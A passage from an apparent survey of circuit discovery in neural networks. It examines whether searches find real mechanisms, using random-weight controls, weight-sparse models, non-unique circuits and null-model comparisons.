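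A shuffled network differs from an untrained one because its weights keep the sizes that training gave them, including any unusually large ones. Conmy and colleagues also mention no change to the embeddings or the output layer. Anything left from training could make a search easier. Zhong and Andreas, for example, got random attention layers to perform a task much like induction by training only the embeddings and the output layer. But useful circuits could also be harder to find among shuffled trained weights than among fresh random ones, since Ramanujan and colleagues found that success in finding subnetworks that perform well depends heavily on the weight distribution. So ACDC's poor fit to a shuffled 16-head model is only weak evidence about how it would do on an untrained model, especially a larger one.

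### Following a mask through training

Another approach is to repeat the search at many points during training. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, looked for circuits that compute an intermediate variable, a quantity the model might work out on the way to its answer. Their method, circuit probing, trains a mask over the neurons in one attention or MLP block so that the block's outputs point in similar directions when the variable has the same value and in different directions when it doesn't.

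The test of the mask stores one output of the masked block for each value of the variable, then labels each new output with the value of the nearest stored one. This classifier is so simple that it can contribute little to computing the variable itself. A second test removes the circuit from the model and measures how the model's answers change.

A one-layer transformer learned to compute $(a^2 + b) \bmod 113$, the remainder when $a^2 + b$ is divided by 113, after training on a third of all possible pairs of $a$ and $b$. It memorised these pairs early and learned to handle new ones much later, a pattern known as grokking. Its accuracy on new pairs rose slowly for 10,000 epochs (passes through the training examples) and was nearly perfect by epoch 17,500.

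Circuit probing's accuracy for $a^2$ started low and rose gradually, passing 90% before epoch 10,000. The circuit therefore took shape before the model's answers on new pairs improved much. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal signals, could identify $a^2$ almost from the start.

Lepori and colleagues then tested for $b^2$, which the model does not need. In the fully trained model, the masks scored 54.9% and the linear probes scored 100%.

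Chance for the masks is about 50% here because each nonzero square modulo 113 has two square roots. For example, 2 and 111 both have the square 4, since $111^2 = 12{,}321 = 109 \times 113 + 4$. Suppose the stored example for the value 4 came from $b = 2$. A block that only passes on which number it has read will produce similar outputs for other examples with $b = 2$, so the test will label those correctly and generally mislabel examples with $b = 111$. The block can therefore get about half the answers right without squaring anything.

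The linear probe can do much better because it has trained weights for every possible answer. It can learn from examples that both 2 and 111 map to 4, even if the model never computes $b^2$. That is also why it could identify $a^2$ so early. The trained head in the BERT experiment could presumably learn each word's usual tag in a similar way.

When Lepori and colleagues removed the failed $b^2$ circuit from the attention block, the model's performance collapsed anyway. The search had selected neurons that the model needed for something else. A large drop after ablation therefore does not show that a circuit computes the variable it was selected for. They knew this circuit had failed only because they had tested its outputs first.

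In a related experiment, the search returned nothing for two of the four quantities tested. The model was trained on $(a^2 - b^2) \bmod 113$, which can be computed either from the two squares or as $(a+b)(a-b)$. Masks for $a^2$ and $-b^2$ reached 99% accuracy. For $a+b$ and $a-b$, accuracy was 1% and the masks were empty, because the size penalty had removed every neuron. The masks for the squares were not very selective, since each kept about 53% of the attention block's parameters. Removing the parameters in one of these masks cut accuracy to below 1%, but removing half of a block might well do that whatever the half computes.

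These experiments show that a neuron-level search can fail early in training and succeed later on the same model. But the model was only 128 numbers wide, and the search could use only one block at a time. Wider random transformers can be much more capable, as Zhong and Andreas found when they trained only the embeddings and output layer.

### Speech models with random weights

The most direct recent test is by Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*. They used DiscoGP, a method that Yu and colleagues developed for text models and that learns masks for both single weights and edges. It minimises

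$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first term rewards the circuit for giving the right answers, the second rewards it for leaving out only parts that cannot do the task by themselves, and the third penalises size. The $\lambda$s weight the last two terms.

They applied it to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two transformers pretrained on recorded speech. The tasks included identifying vowels, consonants, spoken keywords and the speaker's emotion. As a control, they ran the search with random, frozen weights in both the speech model and the classification head. They also tested trained speech models with random heads. The table gives accuracy on test recordings. "Trained" and "random" refer first to the speech model and then to the head. The last column shows the full trained speech model with a trained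 head and no mask.

| Task | Model | Circuit: trained, trained | Circuit: trained, random | Circuit: random, random | No mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels (15) | HuBERT | 89.2% | 88.0% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 85.6% | 85.3% | 74.3% | 55.3% |
| Consonants (24) | HuBERT | 79.4% | 85.0% | 57.4% | 78.2% |
| | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 81.2% | 81.4% | 57.6% | 48.1% |
| Keywords (11) | HuBERT | 91.4% | 93.9% | 79.7% | 97.8% |
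| | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 78.1% | 89.8% |
| Emotion (4) | HuBERT | 63.5% | 63.5% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 64.0% | 65.3% | 58.5% | 59.6% |

The fourth and fifth columns give the fairest comparison, because both have random heads and only the speech model's weights differ. Pretraining helped on all these tasks, by 5 to 28 points. Wei and colleagues argue that if the search were building circuits out of noise, random networks would do as well as pretrained ones. They conclude that DiscoGP's circuits reflect computations the models learned in pretraining.

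The random networks' high scores make this conclusion less secure. Guessing among 15 vowels would be right about 7% of the time, yet the circuit from a random HuBERT was right 77.3% of the time without a trained head, keeping 7.9% of the weights and 1.1% of the edges. The gap between the two columns shows that pretraining mattered, but not how much of the trained circuit's accuracy came from what the model had learned and how much the search added. A search on a trained model could still assemble much of its circuit as it would on a random one.

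The comparison with the unmasked models supports the same conclusion. Circuits from a random Wav2Vec 2.0 beat the full pretrained model with a trained head by 19 points on vowels and 9.5 on consonants. Circuits from the pretrained model beat it by more than 30 points on both tasks. These circuits must therefore do something that the full model with a trained head doesn't. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the masks may adapt the model somewhat as fine-tuning does, and that removing weights may also reduce overfitting.

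They interpret the success with random heads as evidence that the relevant computation is in the speech model, not in the head. It is also evidence of how flexible the masks are. A random head links each vowel to an arbitrary pattern of signals that pretraining could not have prepared the model to produce, so the search must have changed the model's output to suit the head.

On a further task, detecting fake speech, circuits from trained and random versions of Wav2Vec 2.0 scored almost the same, 88.7% and 89%. But about nine in ten recordings in the dataset are fake, so a circuit could do equally well by labeling every recording fake.

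All of these results come from searches that could mask single weights, which gives them far more capacity than ACDC. Wei and colleagues did not report a search over edges alone on random weights. The results are therefore most relevant to DiscoGP and other weight-level methods, and do not show how often a search over heads or edges would succeed.

### Untrained language models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published large-scale test of the usual edge-level methods on untrained language models. Such a test would run ACDC, Edge Pruning or attribution patching (which uses gradients to score components or edges) on a random model at least as large as GPT-2, then measure how well the resulting circuit does a task such as indirect object identification. Otsuka and colleagues searched random models of this size, but they masked single weights and measured general text prediction.

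The test should be feasible, since anyone can create an untrained copy of GPT-2 Small, but the result would depend on the target and the search method. As with the shuffled networks, the target could not be the random model's own output, so researchers would need to use the correct answers or a trained model's output. Attribution patching could miss a working circuit, much as SNIP missed working subnetworks in random image networks. Edge Pruning seems more likely to find one because it learns its mask step by step, as edge-popup does.

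Related evidence comes from very small networks and from searches for something other than circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work by Méloux and colleagues, who searched toy models exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations, including for random networks. An exhaustive search won't miss a circuit that exists, but it is possible only for tiny networks.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for features in much larger language models. A feature here is a small group of dimensions inside a model that responds to words with related meanings. As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure on untrained copies of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B, with one random seed. None of the 175 features passed their threshold in Qwen or Gemma, and 11 did in Mistral. In a second search, without predefined features, they tried 200 candidates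 per model and found only one feature, also in Mistral, and its words had no common meaning. The untrained models still scored somewhat above chance, which the researchers attribute to similarities between word embeddings that survive the random layers.

This result is encouraging because it shows that a method can return almost nothing on untrained models with billions of weights. But the method looks for individual features, and other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find apparently interpretable features in random transformers. A circuit search also has many more combinations to try than a search for individual features.

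*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares circuits "with random initializations" in models from GPT-2 up to 4 billion parameters, but the phrase refers to three random seeds for the search, each with different prompts, on the same trained models. Across seeds, the circuits generally shared at least 80% of their combined edges. This shows that the search is stable, but a search could also return a stable circuit from one set of random weights.

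### Tracing a trained circuit back to its initial weights

If a random network already contains a rough version of a circuit, training might simply strengthen it. Studies of small models give this idea some support. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained attention-only transformers on tasks such as finding an earlier occurrence of a token and copying what followed it. Several circuits in the same model could solve such a task. The initial weights determined which one developed, and the boundaries between outcomes were sharp, so a small change in those weights could produce a different circuit.

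Musat and colleagues could follow this competition by tracking a few numbers, each measuring how strongly a particular head performs a simple operation such as looking one position back. These numbers describe the whole model if its weights start within a certain low-dimensional set, because they prove that gradient descent then keeps the weights there. The proof does not show that training pulls ordinary random weights towards this set, although they saw this happen in experiments. Their result also concerns which circuit training will build, which is different from finding a circuit that already works before training.

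*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) examines initial weights more closely, in a small network that learns to detect whether all four inputs in any of several groups are on. One way for a neuron to detect a group is to respond positively to all four of its inputs. With random signs, about one neuron in 16 has this pattern for a given group, and another four in 16 have just one sign wrong. The patterns in the trained network tended to develop in places that were already close to correct. Other places that started close to correct did not develop the pattern, especially on neurons that were already handling many groups.

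Masking alone had a large effect. In one example, Bebchuk and Shavit reset the largest 25% of a trained network's weights to their initial values and deleted the other 75%. The deletion created many new detection patterns, and the masked network reached 85.6% accuracy. Training the remaining weights raised this to 96.3%, compared with 97.8% for the full trained network. As with Zhou and colleagues' supermasks, choosing the mask required training the network first.

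When Bebchuk and Shavit retrained the masked network, the same pattern often reappeared on a different neuron. Someone tracing the circuit neuron by neuron would lose track of it, even though the network still performed the same computation. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claims to toy models.

In language models, the parts of a circuit can change long after it first appears. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows induction heads in three models with about a billion parameters each, and compares the heads that first showed the behaviour with those in the final circuit. The two groups shared 33% of their combined heads in Pythia and OLMo, and 29% in OLMoE. OLMo kept all its early heads and added others, while Pythia and OLMoE lost some of theirs. OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline for induction to 3 times and 1 time by the end of training.

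*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes similar changes in the heads that make verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia models. In the one-billion-parameter model, two heads in layer 15 were responsible for almost all of this agreement early in training. A head in layer 13 had become the most important by step 18,000 and remained so until training ended. None of the models examined had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at step 143,000, and the heads often kept changing after the models' behaviour had stabilised.

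These changes make it hard to trace a final circuit to a group of heads that happened to start with favorable weights, because the heads that perform the task at the end of training may not be the ones that performed it first. The initial weights could still affect which heads take over later, but neither study tests whether the final circuit's heads had any advantage before training.

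## Is the circuit that search returns from a trained model the one the model uses?

The circuit that search returns often only partly matches the one the model uses. Search can return a circuit that looks clear and does its task well but works differently from the full model, and repeated searches on one model can return quite different circuits for the same task. Some of the best evidence comes from models trained specifically to make their circuits easy to read.

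### Models with very few connections

In an ordinary transformer, a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things and connects to everything around it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by training transformers in which nearly all weights are zero. They expected that a neuron with few connections would have to do something simple.

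The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Unlike a model that is masked after training, these models have to learn to work without the missing weights. The method also requires 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary ("dense") model of similar ability.

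Gao and colleagues then searched for circuits for 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. The units were very small: single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The search has five steps:

1. Give every unit an adjustable number, and keep the unit if its number is above zero.
2. Replace the output of every removed unit with its average over the pretraining data.
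3. Adjust the numbers to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each unit kept. As in edge-popup, the forward pass uses a hard cut-off and the backward pass uses a smooth substitute.
4. Find the number of units at which the circuit just reaches the target loss, usually 0.15.
5. Rescale and shift the circuit's final scores to make its probabilities more accurate.

They say it is unclear whether the last step is justified in general. They also ran 256 searches with different settings for each combination of model and task, and the later searches gave much better results than the early ones.

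The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from dense models with similar pretraining loss. One of them, with 12 units and 9 edges, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. An early MLP layer produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. The first indicates that a quotation mark is present, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

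Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested, which determines whether the model writes one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough. For a given number of open brackets, the average falls as the text gets longer. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 that one bracket gives in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would get long nested lists wrong. It did, even with nothing removed, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

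That prediction is good evidence that the bracket circuit describes the full model, because the search never used the model's behaviour on long lists. But the circuit is not typical of what the search returns. Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits for only three tasks, which they chose for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each. They removed surplus units by hand, and in the bracket circuit they also rescaled two signals to compensate for parts they had removed.

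They checked that removing each circuit from an otherwise intact model badly damaged performance. This shows that the model needs something in the circuit, but it doesn't show that the circuit works the same way in isolation. The failed circuit of Lepori and colleagues illustrates this limitation.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

An independent replication trained weight-sparse models on simple English stories, applied nearly the same search, and reproduced most of the main result. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss. On the third, telling questions from statements, only some of the sparse models did. The circuits also looked interpretable.

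The researcher then gave the search a nonsense task that no model should have learned. In the original task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita went home" and continues with "she", or "he" for a male name. In the nonsense version, the correct next word is "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate. The real task needed about 10 units for a similar loss.

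The larger size is somewhat reassuring, since a circuit for the real task was easier to find. But 30 units is still very small, and nobody looking only at the circuit's size and accuracy would suspect that the model doesn't do the task.

The search had to supply little. The model already distinguishes male from female names to choose between "he" and "she", so a mask could reuse that signal and connect it to two different words. The prompts also used only ten names, and sorting them into two groups takes at most ten bits. Even if the model had only 10,000 units, a choice of 30 could encode about 290 bits. The result therefore shows that the search can connect a signal the model already has to an output for which the model doesn't use it, but not that the search can build arbitrary computations.

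### Parts that change when the rest is gone

The replication also compared individual units before and after pruning. In the circuit for the real pronoun task, all the information about the name passes through one attention head. This head attends strongly from the last word to the name in the full model, but it attends equally to every word in the circuit because the search removed all the units that determine its attention pattern.

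The circuit still works because the units it kept for the head's values respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging over the whole phrase gives a weaker version of the same signal. Someone reading the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name, although the full model does the task partly by locating it.

Other units responded to different things in isolation:

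- One unit was negative for female names in the circuit and positive for male names in the full model.
- Another tracked the gender of the first of two names in the circuit. In the full model, its value at the end of the prompt didn't depend on the first name.
- A third separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

The change in the first unit may not matter much, because it could be a shift in baseline, with male names scoring higher than female names in both cases. The changes in the other two units are more serious because the circuit relies on information that these units don't carry at the relevant position when the whole model runs.

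The researcher also ranked units by how much the full model's loss rose when each was removed, and checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. All the circuits examined did poorly on this test. However, many of the missing units were active on nearly all inputs and had no clear meaning. They may only keep signals within their usual range, so their absence may not be a serious problem.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

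A circuit that follows a different rule from the model can still pass a test if the test examples don't separate the two rules. The replication used a simplified version of indirect object identification to show this. The prompts have the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the correct next word is the pronoun for the first name, here "him". The search saw only prompts with one male and one female name, so two rules would give perfect answers:

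| First name | Second name | Correct word | Match the first name | Use the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Mia | Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo | Peter | him | him | her |
| Mia | Rita | her | her | him |

The full model chose the right pronoun 89% of the time when the two names differed in gender and 81% of the time when they matched. It can't have been relying on the opposite of the second name's gender, because that rule always gives the wrong pronoun when the genders match.

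The researcher ran the search 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts. These circuits followed the wrong rule, even though the full model mostly follows the right one. Only the seed determined which rule a run returned.

More varied prompts would have ruled out this mistake. But a researcher has to know which rules to exclude before choosing the prompts, and circuit search is meant to help find out which rule the model uses.

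### How normalisation can amplify a weak signal

Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before a component reads it, helps to explain how so few units can do a task. In simplified form, it divides the list of numbers by its overall size. Pruning can exploit this as follows:

1. In the full model, many units each add a little to the signal for the correct word. Many others write unrelated information to the residual stream.
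2. The search keeps a few of the useful units and removes most of the rest.
3. The useful signal becomes weaker, but the residual stream as a whole shrinks even more.
4. The final normalisation divides by this smaller size, so the remaining signal grows.
5. The output layer receives a strong signal for the correct word.

Suppose the useful signal has size 3 in the full model and everything else has size 4, at right angles to it. The total size is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. After pruning, the useful signal has size 0.6 and everything else has size 0.45, for a total of 0.75.

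| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit with the full model's divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful signal | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Divisor | 5 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Signal after normalisation | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.12 |

The circuit contains only a fifth of the useful signal, but it affects the output layer more strongly than the full model does. If it used the full model's divisor, its effect would be much weaker.

The replication found signs of this effect. The residual stream was smaller in the pruned models just before the final normalisation. When the researcher froze the normalisation divisors at their full-model values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so part of the small circuits' apparent success had come from rescaling.

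However, freezing the divisors did not reliably lead to the right rule. On the pronoun task with two names, it made the circuits better on same-gender prompts in a model of width 3,072 but worse in a model of width 1,024. The researcher tuned the search settings once for each model and used them for all 100 seeds, so lucky or unlucky settings could explain some of the difference. Freezing the divisors still seems sensible because it removes one way for a circuit to differ from the model, but others remain.

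### How far the criticism reaches

Gao and colleagues considered whether ablation might make circuits look better than they are, and argued that pushing a model's signals outside their usual range should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is probably true of an ablation chosen at random. But a search tries many combinations and keeps the ones that help, so rare exceptions can dominate its results. Scoring each mask under many random or adversarially chosen ablations could make such exceptions harder to exploit.

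The replication differed from the original in one important way, replacing removed units with zero instead of their average because this usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits, although even the simple pronoun task would then have needed around 100 units. The failures are therefore not direct evidence about the circuits Gao and colleagues published, and the bracket circuit's successful prediction is evidence for it. But Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully meet stricter standards of faithfulness.

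The researcher blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training. A model could have simple internal mechanisms even if this search misdescribes them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports that possibility by examining single weights instead of pruned circuits. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models could be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. It is not yet known whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones when the circuits must also be faithful.

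### Many explanations for one tiny network

The 77 successful seeds also raise the more general problem that a search can return several circuits that are equally good by its own standard. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

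They ran each subgraph as if it were a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to explain each one as a logic circuit by assigning every neuron a simple operation, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its outputs. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid explanations in total, an average of about 536 each.

Starting from the explanation instead of the circuit also failed to give a single answer. Méloux and colleagues took two ways of computing XOR from simpler logical operations and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They counted a match only if changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

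These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection. Still, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the width of the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, and none of the networks had exactly one explanation.

Training a network to compute more logical operations at once, up to four, instead reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models do a huge number of tasks, which might reduce the ambiguity, but they are also much larger than these networks. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that large transformers could behave differently.

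### Two circuits with almost no shared edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same ambiguity in GPT-2 Small. They used DiscoGP to select edges, with everything outside the circuit set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an added penalty for reusing its edges:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(\ell_e)$$

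Here $E$ is the set of all edges, $R$ is the set of edges in the earlier circuit, and $\sigma(\ell_e)$ is the search's score, between 0 and 1, for keeping edge $e$.

For indirect object identification, this produced circuit A with 1,158 edges and circuit B with 1,289. Both always ranked the correct name above the other name. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. That is roughly double the 46 or so edges that two random circuits of these sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. They found similar pairs for eight other tasks, with overlaps of 5% to 11%.

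They also ran 20 searches for each task. The results for indirect object identification were:

| Searches | Average edges per circuit | Edges in at least one circuit | Edges in all 20 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds only | 987 | 6,560 | 20 | 99.95% |
| With the overlap penalty | 929 | 7,382 | 11 | 99.59% |

Chen and colleagues label the first row "Random Init", but this refers to random starting values for the mask. Every run used GPT-2's trained weights.

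Few edges appear in all 20 circuits, but if each search had picked about 3% of the edges at random, almost certainly none would. The 11 shared edges in the second row were over 90% accurate by themselves, and a subset of three reached 86.7%. So these circuits have a common core, even though most of their edges differ.

The three edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. That head is one of the "negative" heads that Wang and colleagues found, which normally lower the correct name's score. In this circuit, though, no edges determine where the head attends, so it should attend equally to every token. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it would then lower John's score twice and Mary's once, leaving Mary's score higher. If this explanation is right, the smallest circuit succeeds by using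 a head in a way that the full model doesn't.

It is less clear how much GPT-2 Small normally depends on these edges. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is puzzling because the edges form a single chain, and removing one already breaks it.

When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three edges, the search could no longer find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It succeeded again when they split the prompts by whether the correct name came first or second. They conclude that no part of the core is indispensable. But within each group the correct name is always in the same place, so these circuits may be doing the easier task of copying the name from that place without checking which name is repeated.

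### Why the circuits differ

Some of the variation comes from arbitrary details of the search. Chen and colleagues found that ACDC returned different circuits when it tested the heads within a layer in a different order. The circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges appeared in all of them.

How similar the circuits are also depends on what the search optimises. With Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits for indirect object identification had an overlap of 6.4% when the search minimised task loss. When it matched the full model's output probabilities instead, the lowest overlap was 34%, which is still far from a unique circuit. Chen and colleagues argue that matching the output makes the search keep edges unrelated to the task, so the circuits look more stable than they are. Another interpretation is that task loss constrains the search too little, because many subgraphs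 can rank one name above another but fewer can also reproduce the rest of the model's output.

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that different circuits with nearly the same output should be common. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable patterns of output, at least two circuits must produce almost the same pattern. They give conditions under which these two circuits share few edges. The argument resembles the subset-sum argument behind strong lottery tickets.

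The argument is weaker for a real model and a large test set. In its simplest form, the proof counts one removable unit for each head and MLP layer, which gives GPT-2 Small $2^{156}$ possible circuits. If each prompt produces two scores, and each score can take only two distinguishable values, eighty prompts allow $2^{160}$ patterns. That is more than the number of circuits, so counting alone no longer guarantees that two of them match. Even a guaranteed match would show only that two circuits agree with each other, and the proof separately assumes that their outputs stay close to the full model's. The proof also leaves out normalisation layers.

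### Different edges, same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues also find that circuits differ from run to run, but they interpret the differences as mostly superficial. They used ACDC on five Pythia models to extract 75 circuits for copying a sequence of words. Some prompts used common words and others used rare ones. If a model handled rare words with a different mechanism, a circuit found on rare words should work less well on common ones.

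The circuits found on different groups of words were less specialised than their low overlap suggested. In the largest model, they shared only about 37% of their combined edges. But adding the edges found for only one group to the edges shared by all groups raised accuracy on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on that group. In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

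Repeated searches on the same kind of words also returned different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs, although the circuits were about equally accurate. Keeping only the edges that appear in most runs is therefore an easy way to remove some of the noise.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of each prompt told the model whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and that answering from the table relied on MLP layers. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. It is therefore informative that the tests found no such split between rare and common words, though the control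 used very small models built to have two mechanisms.

Another of their tests is weaker than it looks. They replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another word group. Except in the smallest model, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time. But they report this result for the layer where the swap worked best, which was always in the last quarter of the model. By then, the residual stream may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms that write the answer in the same form would both pass this test.

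Bayat Makou and colleagues agree with Chen and colleagues that a single search doesn't identify a unique set of edges. The two papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu. Chen and colleagues describe the alternative circuits they find as separate mechanisms that are all active when GPT-2 runs normally, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results show unstable searches and interchangeable subgraphs but don't settle whether a model contains several independent pathways.

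Chen and colleagues' figures make it doubtful that circuits A and B are independent pathways. When they removed only circuit A from GPT-2 Small, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly below chance, even though about 93% of circuit B's edges remained. Either B depends heavily on the few edges it shares with A, or it works only when the rest of the network is switched off. The drop also doesn't prove that A is the mechanism the model uses, because DiscoGP's objective favors circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model fail. The search could have met that objective partly by choosing edges whose removal upsets the balance among the remaining parts.

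## What should a discovered circuit be compared with?

High accuracy means little by itself, since a search can find an accurate circuit even for a nonsense task. To interpret a circuit's score, researchers need a null model, a comparison case that lacks the structure in question. It shows what a method reports when there is nothing to find. There are four main kinds for circuits:

| Null model | What stays the same | What changes | Question it answers |
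|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraphs of the same size | Trained weights and task | Nobody searches for the subgraph | Is the circuit better than a typical part of the model? |
| Untrained network | Search and task | All weights have random starting values | Could the search succeed without any training? |
| Reset network | Search and task | Some or all trained weights are shuffled or redrawn | Does success depend on how training arranged those weights? |
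| Control task | Search and trained weights | The correct answers are arbitrary | Could the search fit almost any task to this model? |

### Random subgraphs

Random subgraphs are the easiest comparison to make, and researchers still use them. *S^3martCirc* (2026), which presents a search method for GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models, includes randomly chosen nodes as a lower bound.

A method should beat this bound, but doing so proves little, because the search chose its circuit from many candidates. Suppose subgraphs differ in performance only because of chance differences in their weights. A search that tries 10,000 of them and keeps the best will return one from roughly the top 0.01%. If a researcher then draws 100 new random subgraphs, the chosen one has a 10,000/10,100, or about 99%, chance of beating them all. Testing on new prompts won't remove this advantage, since the chosen subgraph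 really is better than most.

In 2009, neuroscientists drew attention to a similar mistake by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this experiment.

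A study from particle physics shows how common good subgraphs can be. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer with 16 attention heads to recognise the sprays of particles, called jets, that top quarks produce. They zeroed each head in turn and took the six whose removal mattered most as their circuit. Its AUC was 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full model. (AUC is the probability that the model scores a random top-quark jet above a random jet of another kind, so 0.5 is chance.)

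They then tested 200 random sets of six heads. The average AUC was only 0.869, but 8 of the sets did at least as well as the circuit. There are 8,008 ways to choose six heads from 16, so this rate implies about 320 sets at least as good as the circuit. With a sample of 200, the true number could plausibly be from 140 to 620. Someone who tried 25 random sets and kept the best would typically do about as well as the circuit.

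Rai and Ganguly acknowledge that their circuit is not uniquely good. They argue that it is also valuable for its clear structure, in which early heads pass a signal through middle heads to a final head. That may be right, but they compared the random sets only on AUC, so some of the eight could have an equally clear structure.

A fairer comparison also selects the best of the random subgraphs. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* does this for the 20 edges that a gradient-based search ranked highest. The researchers compared the damage from removing these edges with the damage from removing two alternatives: the most damaging of 100 random sets of 20 edges from ranks 21 to 200, and the most damaging block of 20 neighbouring ranks in that range. In every model, removing the top 20 edges did more damage than either alternative. This is a harder test than beating an average random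 set, especially since the search had already ranked the alternatives fairly highly.

### Tests on six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned common claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts. The test allows anything from 40% to 60%.
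- **Independence:** when the circuit is removed, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score on it.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing most edges from paths that the researchers added at random.

They applied these tests to six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a program that compiles human-written code into transformer weights, so their correct circuits are known. The induction and docstring circuits came from very small transformers. The docstring task is to predict the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. The last two were the GPT-2 Small circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and for the year task.

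| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reverse a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr, proportion of x's | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Year task | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits passed every test, which suggests that the tests are reasonable. The year and IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small both failed all of them. Shi and colleagues could also remove about half of the edges in the year circuit and about 20% in the IOI circuit with little effect on how closely each matched the model.

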